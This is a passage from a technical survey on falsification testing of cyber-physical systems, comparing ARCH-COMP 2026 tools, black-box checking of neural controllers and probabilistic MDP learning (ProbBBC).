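Breach offers several optimisers. Waga compared FalCAuN with one of them, CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that keeps moving its sampling distribution towards the best inputs so far. The distribution also captures which input values should change together, so if the best runs all combine high throttle with low brake, later samples will mostly do the same. CMA-ES struggles when the scores are uninformative. *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (Ernst, Zhang and Sedwards, 2018) tested the requirement that a car in fourth gear always exceeds a speed of 40. Runs that never reach fourth gear all get the same score. CMA-ES found a violation in 6 of 50 trials, while random sampling found one in 49 of 50.

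PSY-TaLiRo, which competes under the name Ψ-TaLiRo, uses Bayesian optimisation. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to predict a score, with an uncertainty, for every untried input. The next simulation uses an input with a low predicted score or high uncertainty. The competition version, ConBO-LS, searches for violations of all of a system's requirements together. Ψ-TaLiRo also includes Part-X, which divides the input space into boxes, fits a separate model in each, and keeps splitting the boxes that it cannot yet classify. Part-X also estimates what share of all inputs violates the requirement.

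ForeSee addresses the scale problem described earlier, in which the large values of engine speed can hide the effect of car speed. When a requirement combines the two with "or", ForeSee scores one part numerically and only checks whether the other holds, so it never compares engine speed with car speed. The possible choices of which part to score form a tree that follows the structure of the formula. ForeSee explores this tree with Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more simulations on the branches that have done well so far but still tries the others occasionally. Within a branch, CMA-ES does the numerical search.

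ARIsTEO targets models that take hours to simulate. It fits a fast substitute, called a surrogate, that predicts each output as a weighted sum of a few earlier outputs and inputs. An ordinary optimiser searches the surrogate for a violation, and ARIsTEO then tests the result on the real model. If the violation is spurious, ARIsTEO refits the surrogate and searches again. Black-box checking uses the same loop, but with a state machine instead of a weighted sum. In *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models* (2019), ARIsTEO found 23.9% more violations than S-TaLiRo, in 31.3% less time. On two versions of an industrial model, it found violations of all three requirements in about four hours each, while S-TaLiRo found none within four hours.

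FlexiFal's surrogate is a decision tree that predicts the robustness directly from the input. Each leaf covers a range of values for each input. FlexiFal picks a leaf with negative predicted robustness, or the leaf with predicted robustness closest to zero if there is none, and uses its ranges to generate new inputs. If none of them violates the requirement, it collects more data and retrains the tree.

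CRLFal uses reinforcement learning. One neural network chooses the next piece of the input signal based on the system's current outputs, and a second estimates how much reward that choice will eventually bring. After each piece, a monitor calculates the reward from how much the latest behaviour contributes to a violation. The networks therefore get feedback during a run, whereas most other tools get only one number at the end.

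GLLMPro prompts a large language model, GPT-5, for up to eight candidate inputs at a time. The prompt contains the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the scores of earlier attempts. Before simulation, a filter discards candidates that are malformed, outside the allowed ranges or already tried.

### What the tools keep for the next requirement

Waga's objection that optimisation tools discard their earlier runs no longer applies to all of them. ConBO-LS combines all of a system's requirements into one, uses the scores on one requirement to learn about others, and drops each requirement once it finds a violation. FalCAuN reuses its learned machine for every requirement. The other entries start a new search for each one.

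Some optimisation-based tools could reuse more of what they learn than they currently do. ARIsTEO's surrogate predicts the system's outputs, so a tester could reuse it for any requirement about those outputs. FlexiFal's tree predicts the score for one formula, and CRLFal's rewards also come from one formula, so both would need retraining for a new formula.

### The 2026 competition

The falsification category of ARCH-COMP 2026 had eight entries. Each team ran its own tool ten times on each requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per run, and submitted the violating inputs it found. Khandait and colleagues then checked that each input lay within the allowed ranges and violated the requirement, and that the reported robustness agreed with the verdict.

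Teams could enter under two formats. The first allows any piecewise continuous input signal. Each team may choose how to describe the signal, as long as the choice is "reasonable" and uses no extra knowledge of the solution. The second fixes the shape of the signal, for example to five-second constant pieces for the car transmission. FalCAuN supports only signals made of straight lines between control points, so it has no results in the second format.

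The table gives results from the first format. Each cell shows the number of trials out of ten that found a violation, followed by the average number of simulations in those trials. A dash means there is no entry. The table omits the systems with neural controllers, the requirements about gear changes (which FalCAuN's two-second steps rule out), and a few others.

| Requirement | Random | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | CRLFal | FalCAuN | FlexiFal | ForeSee | ConBO-LS |
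|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car: speed below 120 for 20 s (AT1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 (31) | 10 (448) | – | 8 (473) | 0 |
| Car: engine below 4,750 for 10 s (AT2) | 10 (8) | 10 (17) | 10 (179) | 10 (21) | 10 (128) | 10 (64) | 7 (52) | 10 (10) |
| Car: low engine speed, so speed below 50 for 8 s (AT6b) | 10 (251) | 0 | 8 (280) | 10 (53) | 0 | 10 (265) | 10 (252) | 9 (545) |
| Car: low engine speed, so speed below 65 for 20 s (AT6c) | 10 (185) | 0 | 9 (297) | 10 (35) | 10 (449) | 10 (255) | 10 (149) | 10 (249) |
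| Car: AT6b, AT6c and the 4-second version together (AT6abc) | 10 (59) | 0 | 10 (183) | 10 (43) | 10 (616) | 10 (200) | 10 (163) | 10 (66) |
| Five cars: last gap at most 40 (CC1) | 10 (10) | 10 (30) | 10 (59) | 10 (5) | 10 (198) | 10 (192) | 10 (39) | 10 (23) |
| Five cars: last gap reaches 15 every 30 s (CC2) | 10 (15) | 10 (10) | 10 (123) | 10 (4) | 10 (38) | – | 0 | 10 (20) |
| Five cars: first gap stays small or last gap grows (CC3) | 10 (78) | 10 (31) | 10 (107) | 10 (14) | 10 (61) | 10 (280) | 10 (14) | 10 (62) |
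| Five cars: five-second stretches with a safe last gap (CC4) | 0 | 0 | 2 (618) | 8 (44) | 10 (474), unconfirmed | – | 8 (523) | 0 |
| Five cars: every gap above 7.5 (CCx) | 7 (338) | 6 (446) | 10 (269) | 10 (40) | 0 | 10 (1,100) | 10 (102) | 10 (232) |
| Pacemaker: between 8 and 15 paces in 10 s | 8 (572) | 10 (641) | 10 (130) | – | 0 | – | 0 | 10 (201) |

FalCAuN has results for 12 requirements on systems without neural controllers, and random sampling did better on nine of them. On AT2, random sampling needed about 8 simulations, compared with 128 for FalCAuN. FalCAuN was clearly better only on AT1, where it found a violation in every trial and random sampling found none. The two did about equally well on CC3, and the validator did not confirm the violations FalCAuN reported for CC4.

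The input symbols may be one reason for the weak results. Three of FalCAuN's six symbols for the car press the brake fully, so a random word keeps the brake released for the first ten seconds only about one time in 32. The random sampler instead chooses from the whole range of brake pressures, and a tool that sets the brake at only a few moments holds each value for longer.

The pacemaker failure probably has a similar cause. For this benchmark, ATheNA uses a hand-written score that rewards keeping the requested heart rate low throughout the run. To do the same, FalCAuN would have to choose its lowest value, 50, at nearly all of its 20 steps. The pace count is also a whole number, so many small changes to the input don't change the score. Five runs, each holding one of FalCAuN's five values constant, would have tested this explanation directly.

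### The speed limit: learning or full throttle?

AT1 is difficult because the violation lies in a corner of the input space. Full throttle throughout takes the car only 0.21 over the limit. With seven throttle values and three brake values spread over 50 seconds, a violation requires four throttle values near their maximum and two brake values near zero. Random sampling found no violation in up to 15,000 attempts over the ten trials.

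Limiting the tool to a few extreme input values isn't enough either. With FalCAuN's six symbols and two-second steps, the car has to receive full throttle and no brake about ten times in a row. Choosing symbols at random produces that sequence roughly once in 60 million tries, so something has to guide the search towards it.

It's unclear whether the learned machine did this. If FalCAuN searched for AT1 alone, its only threshold was 120, and the machine would have had one state and predicted nothing before the first violation. The equivalence test would then have had to find the violation without the machine's help. If it used the genetic algorithm from Waga's 2020 experiments, 448 simulations would cover about three groups of 150 words, probably too few to build ten full-throttle steps from random words.

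If FalCAuN instead searched for violations of several requirements at once, the learner would have found from the other thresholds, such as 35, 50 and 65, that full throttle moves the car from one speed band to the next, and the model checker could have used that. The simulation counts don't settle whether it did so. AT1 took 448 simulations and AT6c took 449, as if the tool had confirmed one immediately after the other. But any input that violates the 4-second requirement also violates AT6abc, so a shared search should have found those two violations almost together, and their counts are 501 and 616.

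In any case, AT1 doesn't need learning. Throttle and brake each have two extremes, which makes four constant inputs, and one of these four violates the requirement. Ernst and colleagues built a search around this idea. Their tool, FalStar, starts with extreme values held for long periods and gradually adds intermediate values and shorter pieces. They tried it on an easier version of AT1 that lasts 30 seconds, with 50 trials of at most 300 simulations:

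| Method | Trials that found a violation | Average simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 43 | 106.6 |
| CMA-ES (Breach) | 50 | 39.7 |
| FalStar | 50 | 8.5 |

FalStar's advantage was larger still on a fuel controller, where it needed 3.9 simulations on average and CMA-ES needed 121. Ernst and colleagues think that many falsification problems have a large number of violating inputs, so exploring coarsely works better than tuning precisely.

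A tool that starts from extreme inputs can also find violations that need moderate ones. One requirement FalStar was tested on resembles AT6b, which FalCAuN never violated. Violating it requires the car to reach a speed of 50 within ten seconds while the engine stays at or below 2,700 revolutions per minute. FalStar did this in all 50 trials, with about 48 simulations on average, and random sampling did it twice. FalStar could try finer throttle settings when the coarse ones failed, whereas FalCAuN's list of values is fixed before the search begins.

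Language models find violations of AT1 even faster. Under the second input format, GLLMPro found one in its first simulation in all ten trials. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues removed information from the prompt to test what the language model contributes. When the prompt listed the inputs only by number, the small model GPT-5 nano needed about 25 simulations and failed in one trial of ten. When the prompt included the formula and named the inputs as throttle and brake, it needed 1.4 and never failed. The difference comes from what the model learned about cars in training, which may have included the benchmark itself, public since 2015.

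ATheNA's failure in all ten trials is harder to explain, because its hand-written score rewarded raising the lowest throttle value and reducing the highest brake value, which should lead towards a falsifying input. ATheNA searches over real numbers with simulated annealing, which may move towards a corner of the input space without getting close enough to it. A fixed list of values that includes 100 avoids this problem. Running CMA-ES or simulated annealing on FalCAuN's six symbols would separate the effect of the list from the effect of learning, but the competition has no such entry.

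### What the scores do not measure

The table counts simulations separately for each requirement, so any saving from reusing a learned machine doesn't appear. FalCAuN's counts for the five car requirements it violated add up to 2,142 simulations, but the true total is lower if some of the searches shared runs. ConBO-LS is also at a disadvantage, because its 1,500 simulations cover all the requirements of a system, while the other tools are allowed 1,500 for each. For the car transmission, it had to divide them among ten requirements. Part-X, from the same toolbox, had up to 2,000 simulations per requirement and violated AT1 in all ten trials, using 35 simulations on average.

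ConBO-LS also samples 100 points before it starts to optimise. Its averages on AT2, AT6abc and most of the five-car requirements are below 100, so the Bayesian optimisation contributed little or nothing to those results.

The columns describe different search problems, because CRLFal and FlexiFal support only the second input format and their teams copied those figures into the table for the first. The format can affect the results more than the algorithm does. For example, one requirement is that the car stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after changing into it. Random sampling found a violation in one trial out of ten under the first format and in all ten under the second, where it needed about 20 simulations on average.

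Ten successes out of ten can also be weaker evidence than they appear. For all nine requirements for which FalCAuN found violations in 2026, its average number of simulations is a whole number and equals the median. This would be very unlikely if the trials had differed, so the tool probably repeated the same run ten times. If so, "ten out of ten" and "none out of ten" each describe a single run.

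The average simulation counts leave out failed trials, so a tool that succeeds only in a few lucky trials can look efficient. On the fourth-gear requirement described earlier, CMA-ES averaged 17.8 simulations and random sampling 67, but CMA-ES failed in 44 of 50 trials.

The scores also leave out the engineers' time and the simulations used before the trials. ATheNA's team reverse-engineered each model to write its scoring functions, and FlexiFal's team searched by trial and error for the smallest initial data set that still succeeded. The scores don't include running time either, because the teams used different computers and versions of Simulink. Leaving it out matters most for language models. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues measured about 82 seconds per attempt for GPT-5 mini on the car, which is worthwhile only if each simulation is slow.

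The validation results are also incomplete. The table gives no count of confirmed violations for FalCAuN, even on requirements that other tools certainly violated. Validation can also reject correct results. ARIsTEO submitted throttle values just below a limit of 61.2, but rounding in the output file raised them to 61.2, so the validator judged them illegal.

### Is the picture stable?

*ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives results for the same systems under the same rules. Random sampling, FlexiFal and ConBO-LS have identical figures in both years, so their rows provide no independent check. FalCAuN's figures for ten of its 12 requirements, including AT1 and AT2, are also identical. For the other two, the number of trials with reported violations rose from five in 2025 to ten in 2026 for CC4, and fell from nine to none for CCx. In 2025 FalCAuN needed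 about 1,019 simulations on average for CCx, close to the limit of 1,500, so a single unlucky run in 2026 could explain the zero.

Other tools' results changed as well. ForeSee found violations of AT1 in five trials in 2025 and eight in 2026, which could be chance. ARIsTEO went from ten successful trials to none on both AT6c and AT6abc. That change could not be chance, yet the two reports describe the same settings. A difference between two tools in one year's table may therefore have causes unrelated to their methods.

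The largest change is that FReaK, which entered in 2025, did not enter in 2026. It found violations of all 16 requirements for the car transmission and the five cars in every trial. It needed about 5 simulations for AT1, 6 for AT6b and 177 for CC4. FReaK also learns a surrogate. It uses simulated runs to fit a model that is linear after the variables are transformed, then computes every state that model can reach. A solver finds the run with the lowest robustness within that set, and FReaK tries it on the real system and uses the new data to improve the model.

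FReaK works much like black-box checking: it learns a model, searches it exhaustively, tests the result and corrects the model. The main difference is that its model is linear, whereas FalCAuN learns a Mealy machine. A linear model fitted to data at half throttle can estimate the effect of full throttle. In a Mealy machine the two are unrelated symbols, so the learner has to observe each one in each state. FReaK's results suggest that learning a model can be very efficient for systems like these cars, and that FalCAuN is less efficient because it describes a smooth system with discrete states. That comparison covers two car models and one year, and a linear model may do worse on systems with abrupt changes of mode.

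Neither report names a winner. In 2026 Khandait and colleagues concluded that no tool had a definitive advantage over all the others, and advised engineers to choose the approach that suits their needs. They accepted partial entries because some tools need time-consuming tuning for each experiment. CRLFal comes closest to a win in the table. With a limit of only 100 simulations per trial, it found violations in all ten trials on nine of the ten requirements it was tested on. However, it has no pacemaker result, and its figures come from the second input format.

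## What has it shown about neural controllers?

Researchers have applied black-box checking to very few neural controllers. The best result is a violation that Waga's group found in a simulated insulin pump. The group's tool, FalCAuN, also searched for failures in a steam condenser with a neural controller in the ARCH competition, but neither it nor any competing tool found one. Other researchers have used automata learning to check recurrent neural networks, but those networks sort sequences into two classes rather than control a system.

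### What a network changes

Black-box checking needs only runs of the system, not a network's weights, so the loop is the same whether the controller is a formula, a program or a network.

A neural controller does not have a short list of branches that a tester can read, as a conventional control program does. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) shows how useful such a list can be. The tool lists the branches that a control program can take in one cycle and works out the range of control signals each branch can produce. With k branches and H cycles there are kᴴ sequences of branches, so the tool groups the sequences and computes bounds on the robustness of each group. It discards the groups that cannot violate the requirement and searches the rest. This sped up the search by up to 98% on a water tank and a car engine. Both systems have conventional controllers, and RampoNN uses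 its neural networks to model the physical process and the requirement.

Recurrent neural controllers also have hidden memory, a set of numbers carried from one reading to the next that affects the output along with the current reading. Tsujio and colleagues assume a controller without memory, but note that their method could treat memory as extra state variables, which would make the analysis larger. A black-box learner needs no such extension because it infers states from behaviour, as it did with the heater's count of requests. Each inferred state reflects the memory of both the network and the process. The tester must clear the network's memory at every reset, or the same input sequence could give different outputs depending on the previous run. Because the memory consists of real numbers, it gives the system another way to have more states than any finite machine can represent.

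Networks can also respond sharply to small changes in their input. Suppose an insulin controller doses sensibly at almost every glucose reading but gives six times too much when the reading is between 151.0 and 151.5. Runs that miss this band look normal, so their robustness values don't guide the search toward it. If the tester can choose "meal" or "no meal" at each of ten steps, there are 1,024 possible patterns. If the glucose readings at the last step are spread evenly over 200 units, two or three of those patterns would hit the band, and the tester would have to run one of them to discover the fault. The learner's output symbols wouldn't reveal the band either, because readings of 150.9 and 151.2 are on the same side of any threshold the requirement is likely to contain.

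Conventional controllers have sharp switches too, such as the heater's cut-off. An engineer can find those in the code and add them as thresholds, but a trained network doesn't contain a list of its switches.

### The insulin pump

FalCAuN was slow to be applied to neural networks partly because it lacked Python support. Waga's 2024 poster lists testing Python classes, "particularly (R)NNs", as a future direction. Waga's FalCAuN project page mentions only Java and Simulink systems, but the group's December 2025 slides add Python.

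In the insulin study, Waga's group connected FalCAuN to a diabetes simulator in which a controller trained by reinforcement learning chooses the insulin dose. The group checked three requirements, using two input symbols, "meal" and "no meal". FalCAuN found a violation in about 117 seconds, with an input that alternates between the two.

Reinforcement learning usually produces a neural network when the task has real-valued readings, but it can also fill in a table of actions. The study is direct evidence about neural controllers only if this controller is a network, which the training method alone makes likely but not certain.

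The learned Mealy machine describes the patient and the controller as a single system that reacts to meals. Each state groups meal histories that seem to have the same effect on what happens next, and the outputs show where glucose lies relative to the thresholds in the requirements. A doctor who knows nothing about neural networks could follow the arrows from the initial state and see which meal patterns the machine predicts to be dangerous. This is an advantage over an optimiser, which returns one bad input and a score. But finished machines predicted poorly in Waga's car experiment, so a doctor should test any such pattern on the simulator before trusting the prediction.

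The machine cannot show whether the network caused the failure. If meals come so often that no pump could keep up, the requirement fails with any controller. With 30-minute steps, for example, an alternating pattern would mean a meal every hour. A tester could check this by running a standard controller on the same virtual patient with the same meals. If the standard controller keeps glucose in range, the trained one caused the failure.

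The 117-second running time is not a good measure of how much the learning helped, because it depends on the simulator. The violating pattern is also very regular, and a tester could try constant meals, no meals and the two alternating patterns by hand in four runs. Cameron and colleagues' optimiser found a violation in a conventional insulin controller even faster. The two times aren't comparable because the simulators and requirements were different, but violations in a simulated insulin loop are evidently not always hard to find.

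The choice of inputs also limits what the study could find. *On the Security of RL-Based Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2026) examines another insulin controller, a deep reinforcement learning system called RL4BG, under two classes of realistic glucose sensor malfunction. A tester whose only symbols are "meal" and "no meal" cannot produce a sensor fault. Adding a faulty version of each would double the symbols to four, and the learner would then have to learn how meals and faults interact.

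### The steam condenser

The ARCH competition includes a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network. The tester controls one input, which can vary between 3.99 and 4.01, or 0.25% either side of 4. Between seconds 30 and 35, the pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5, or about 0.29% either side of the middle. Robustness is the distance to the nearer limit, so no run can score above 0.25.

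No tool found a violation for the condenser in 2026. Khandait and colleagues report zero successes in ten trials for random sampling, ARIsTEO, FalCAuN, ForeSee and ConBO-LS. Part-X also found none. ATheNA's team wrote a scoring function for the condenser that rewards large swings in the steam flow from 29.5 seconds onwards, but the results tables have no ATheNA entry for it.

The controller may always meet the requirement. Part-X estimates that the share of violating inputs is zero under the first input format, with both ends of its 95% confidence interval at zero. This is weak evidence, because Part-X gave the same estimate for CC4, the five-car requirement for which ForeSee found violations in eight of ten trials.

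If a violation exists, the settings don't obviously prevent FalCAuN from finding it. It could choose 3.99, 4.00 or 4.01 at each one-second step, so it could produce the full swing ATheNA's team had in mind. The requirement has a single "always", so the highest and lowest pressures between steps are enough to judge it correctly. But the learner may have received little information. The only thresholds are 87 and 87.5, and if the pressure stayed between them in every run, the learner received the same symbol every time and built a machine with one state. The model checker could then predict nothing, and FalCAuN would have relied on its equivalence test alone.

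The result therefore can't distinguish FalCAuN from the other tools or show how well black-box checking works on a recurrent network. A benchmark can do that only if some tool is known to have found a violation.

### The levitating magnet

The competition's other neural controller, which holds a magnet at a reference position, has known violations, but FalCAuN has no entry for it. Khandait and colleagues give no reason. The table shows how the other tools did on the requirement described earlier, whose tolerance is 0.005 plus 3% of the reference, and on a looser version with 4%. Each cell gives the number of successful trials out of ten and the average number of simulations in those successful trials. A dash means there is no entry.

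| Tool | 3%, first format | 4%, first format | 3%, second format | 4%, second format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 10 (39) | 0 | 10 (277) | 4 (358) |
| ARIsTEO | 3 (25) | 0 | 10 (129) | 1 (305) |
| ATheNA | 10 (198) | – | 10 (53) | – |
| ForeSee | 10 (73) | 9 (326) | 10 (127) | 5 (809) |
| GLLMPro | – | – | 10 (158) | 10 (170) |
| ConBO-LS | 10 (367) | 0 | 10 (76) | 0 |

The validator confirmed the violations from ForeSee, GLLMPro and ConBO-LS but not those from ARIsTEO and ATheNA.

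The 3% version is too easy to be a good test of search methods. Under the first format, random sampling needed fewer simulations than ForeSee or ConBO-LS. The 4% version is much harder, although the tolerance at a reference of 2 rises only from 0.065 to 0.085. Under the first format, random sampling succeeded ten times on the 3% version but never on the 4% version, where ForeSee still succeeded nine times. So this controller often misses the 3% tolerance, but many of the misses are small, and an engineer might reasonably relax the requirement.

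A third magnet requirement, NNx, constrains the magnet's position over the first three seconds, with the reference between 1.95 and 2.05. The magnet must rise above 3.2 within the first second, return to between 1.75 and 2.25 for half a second soon afterwards, and stay between 1.825 and 2.175 from second 2 to second 3. No tool found a violation under the first format. Under the second, random sampling found a violation in eight of the ten trials, and Part-X did in all ten. The same network therefore looks safe or unsafe depending on the shape of the reference signal.

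The timing rules may explain FalCAuN's absence. The magnet has to stay within tolerance for a full second, so each of FalCAuN's steps can last at most one second. But the first format requires jumps in the reference to be at least three seconds apart, and FalCAuN's input mapper has no memory, so it cannot hold a value for three steps before allowing a change. FalCAuN also interpolates linearly between input values, so the reference would change gradually over one second, which may be easier for a controller to follow than a jump.

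### Recurrent networks that read words

A separate line of research checks recurrent networks without any physical process. In 2020 the networks under test were classifiers, which read a word (a sequence of symbols) and accept or reject it. Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020), in *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, compared two ways of checking the requirement that a network never accept certain words.

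One approach is to learn a finite automaton that imitates the network and model-check the automaton. That automaton can become too large to build, because recurrent networks can recognise patterns that no finite automaton can, and the violations it predicts may be spurious. The on-the-fly method instead learns an automaton for only the faulty words, meaning those that the network accepts and the requirement forbids. For each membership query, the program runs the network on the word, evaluates the requirement on it and answers yes if the word is faulty, so every yes is a confirmed violation. This method needs no model checker, and the requirement can be any program that judges a word, even another neural network.

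The table gives the main experiments. The times are averages for the first violation, and they cover several settings of the method.

| What the network judges | Requirement | Result | Time to first violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested brackets of one kind | accepts only correct nesting | none found | – |
| Nested brackets of two kinds | accepts only correct nesting | violated | 5 to 90 s |
| Actions in an online shop | no purchase with an empty cart | violated | 0.7 to 4 s |
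| Actions in an online shop | no two purchases in a row | violated | 37 to 81 s |
| Cruise control events | no braking before the driver has accelerated | none found | – |
| Server logs | no log counts as normal if it contains a symbol seen only in abnormal logs | violated | 1 to 6 s |
| DNA sequences | accepts only sequences with a certain promoter region | none found | – |

For the online shop, Mayr and colleagues put faulty sequences into the training data to see whether the network would learn them and the method would find them, and both happened. The server log result is more informative because nobody planted that fault. The classifier had an accuracy of 98.35% on 33,600 test logs and never mistook an abnormal log for a normal one, yet every run of the method found a forbidden sequence that the classifier labelled as normal. The method generates its own sequences, while the test set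 came from actual logs, so how serious this is depends on whether such sequences occur on a real server.

The cruise control example comes closest to a controller. The network learned from 200,000 event sequences generated by a model that Meinke and Sindhu had published. Learning automata to imitate the whole network worked badly. Seven automata were finished before the time limit, and five of them violated the requirement. Mayr and colleagues then generated two million sequences, and the network accepted none that any of these automata predicted to be violations. The on-the-fly method found no violation in any run and took under half a second on average. With its strictest settings, it tried about 67,000 random sequences, enough to conclude with 99% confidence that fewer than 0.01% of sequences drawn the same way are faulty.

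Learning contributes little to finding the first violation. Until one appears, every entry in the learner's table is negative, so its automaton rejects everything. After a few very short words, the search is just the random sampling of the equivalence test. The same problem arose when Matsumoto and colleagues merged a car's outputs into "fine" and "broken". For the empty-cart rule, Mayr and colleagues found the first violation about ten times faster than they could learn an automaton for the whole network, which mostly shows that random sampling is fast when a run takes microseconds. For "no two purchases in a row", finding the first violation took longer on average than learning that automaton. Once a violation has been found, the learner's automaton becomes useful because it describes the faulty words as a group, which could help an engineer decide what to add to the training data.

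These results don't transfer easily to a control loop. A tester can feed a classifier any word, but in a loop the tester chooses the meals or the reference position, and the physical process determines what the network reads next, partly in response to the network's earlier outputs. Testing the network alone could therefore find failures on readings that the process never produces and miss failures that build up slowly. Runs are also far slower. At 50 seconds per simulation, 67,000 runs would take about 39 days.

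More recently, Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, build a simplified model of a trained reinforcement learning policy, model-check it, and then search for failures on the policy itself. They note that the checking is limited by the quality of the simplified model and the recorded runs behind it. Black-box checking is also limited by the quality of its model, but its learner can run the system to collect data it lacks.

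### The experiment that is missing

The three main studies of FalCAuN's search methods, by Waga, by Shijubo and colleagues, and by Matsumoto and colleagues, all used a car transmission, which has no neural controller. The remaining evidence comes from the insulin pump, where FalCAuN succeeded but no published comparison shows why, and the condenser, where nobody succeeded. We can't tell from either whether a learned machine helps to find failures in a neural controller.

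The magnet would make a better test. A tester could define one output signal as (distance from the reference − 0.005) / reference. The magnet is outside the 3% tolerance when this signal is above 0.03 and outside the 4% tolerance when it is above 0.04. Using both thresholds would give the learner three output symbols, so one machine could serve both requirements. The learner would then find out from the easy 3% violations which reference changes disturb the magnet, and the model checker could use this to look for the harder 4% violations.

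The experiment would be informative only if it also included random sampling and an optimiser restricted to the same few reference values, a control that the comparison with Breach lacked. Each tool should be run with a different random seed in each trial, and the number of simulations should be reported. Repeating the experiment with a conventional controller for the same magnet would show whether the network makes learning harder, for instance through larger learned machines or more spurious predictions.

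Black-box checking could also be tested on retrained controllers. Engineers retrain neural controllers often, and each round can change every weight but leave most of the behaviour the same. Waga noted in 2020 that black-box checking should suit several similar systems, because adaptive model checking can start from an old machine. A tester could learn a machine for one version of the magnet controller, retrain the network with a different random seed, and count how many fewer simulations the new version needs when learning starts from the old machine. The old machine's prefixes and suffixes would be a good starting point if both networks fail after similar reference changes. If small differences in training move the failures elsewhere, the tester would have to repeat most of the equivalence tests.

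## What if the system behaves randomly?

Black-box checking assumes that a system gives the same output every time it gets the same input. Sensor noise and lost network messages break this assumption. So does a controller that samples its actions from probabilities output by a neural network.

*L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues, 2019) uses a faulty coffee machine as an example. The machine beeps when a customer inserts a coin. If the customer then presses the button, the machine serves coffee 80% of the time. Otherwise it resets and the customer loses the coin.

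The ordinary learner cannot handle this machine because it runs "coin, button" once and assumes the output will always be the same. Inserting one coin and inserting two lead to the same state, but if the learner tries the button once after each, the two results differ about one time in three. The learner would then put the two prefixes in different states, and more runs would produce more states that don't exist. Testing a predicted violation once is also no longer enough, because the same input can pass on one run and fail on another.

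### Markov decision processes and strategies

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a state machine whose next state is partly random. It has a finite set of states, an initial state, and an output for each state. For each state and input, it gives a probability distribution over the next state. The coffee machine is an MDP with three states:

| State | Output | Coin leads to | Button leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
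| Start | init | Paid | Start |
| Paid | beep | Paid | Served (80%) or Start (20%) |
| Served | coffee | Paid | Start |

A strategy is a rule for choosing the next input from everything that has happened so far. Suppose a customer wants exactly one coffee and can make four inputs. The fixed sequence "coin, button, coin, button" serves exactly one coffee only 32% of the time, because it usually serves two. Entering "coin, button" once and then stopping works 80% of the time. The best strategy enters "coin, button" and repeats it only after a reset, which works 96% of the time. No fixed sequence can match this, because the strategy's third input depends on the second output.

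When a system behaves randomly, knowing that a violating input exists tells the tester little. The sequence "coin, button" can lose a coin, but so can almost any use of this machine. The tester instead looks for the highest probability of an event that any strategy can achieve. Four inputs allow two attempts, so the highest probability of losing a coin within four inputs is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

A computer can find this number by working backwards. With one input left, the chance of losing a coin from Paid is 0.2. With two left, the chance from Start or Served is also 0.2, because the customer has to pay first. With three left, pressing the button in Paid gives a chance of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. With four left, the customer starts by paying, so the chance from Start is also 0.36. Programs called probabilistic model checkers do this for any MDP and any LTL formula, and they also return a strategy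 that reaches the maximum. A deterministic system is a special case, in which a violating input exists exactly when the highest probability of a violation is 1.

### Learning from counts

*Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* (Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga, 2023) presents ProbBBC, a method that combines this kind of model checking with a learner that Tappler and colleagues had developed.

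The learner keeps a table, as L\* does, but its prefixes include outputs as well as inputs, because "coin, button" can end in either of two states. Each cell holds counts from many runs. After 100 presses of the button in Paid, the cell might read "coffee 78, init 22".

Two cells for the same state will rarely contain exactly the same shares, so the learner has to decide whether a difference is due to chance. If the cells have n₁ and n₂ runs, it treats them as different when the share of some output differs by more than

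(√(1/n₁) + √(1/n₂)) · √(½ ln(2/α)),

where α controls how cautious the test is. With α = 0.05 and 100 runs in each cell, the threshold is 0.27, so the learner could not tell a reset rate of 20% from one of 40%. Telling 20% from 22% takes more than 18,000 runs in each cell.

The learner also separates two cells if an output appears in one and never in the other, which can cause errors when failures are rare. If a state fails 1% of the time and two cells for it have 100 runs each, there is a 46% chance that exactly one of them contains a failure. The learner would then treat the state as two until further runs produced a failure in the other cell.

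### The loop with probabilities

ProbBBC starts with an event, such as a crash, and searches for the strategy most likely to cause it:

1. The learner runs the system until its table is closed and consistent, judged by the statistical test, and builds an MDP as its hypothesis.
2. The model checker computes the best strategy on the hypothesis and the probability it should reach.
3. The tester runs that strategy on the real system many times and counts how often the event occurs.
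4. A t-test, a standard test of whether an average differs from a given value, compares this share with the prediction. If they differ, the tester searches the recorded runs, shortest first, for a point where an output was much more or less common than the hypothesis predicts. If it finds one, the learner uses it to correct the table, and the loop returns to step 1.
5. If the t-test finds no difference, or the search finds no such point, the tester runs an equivalence test with random inputs. A disagreement sends the loop back to step 1. Otherwise the tester stops and reports the strategy and its probability.

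In step 3, the strategy may depend on the current state, but the tester sees only outputs. ProbBBC therefore follows each run on the hypothesis as it happens and uses the hypothesis's state. This works only if the output always identifies the next state. Shijubo and colleagues call an MDP with this property deterministic, even though its transitions are random. The coffee machine is deterministic in this sense because the two possible results of pressing the button in Paid have different outputs.

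Suppose the learner has seen 25 resets in its first 100 attempts on the coffee machine. Its hypothesis therefore has a reset rate of 25%, and the model checker predicts that the best strategy loses a coin within four inputs with probability 0.44. In 5,000 real runs, the strategy loses a coin about 1,800 times (0.36). The difference is more than ten standard errors, so the t-test rejects the prediction. The search then reaches the short run "coin, button", where the real reset rate was about 20%. All 5,000 runs are also added to the learner's table, so the next hypothesis will be close to the truth.

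To keep the chance of an error of ε or more below δ, the number of runs N has to be at least (ln 2 − ln δ) / (2ε²). Shijubo and colleagues used 5,000 runs, which keeps the error below 0.02 with a probability of at least 96%.

### The convergence theorem

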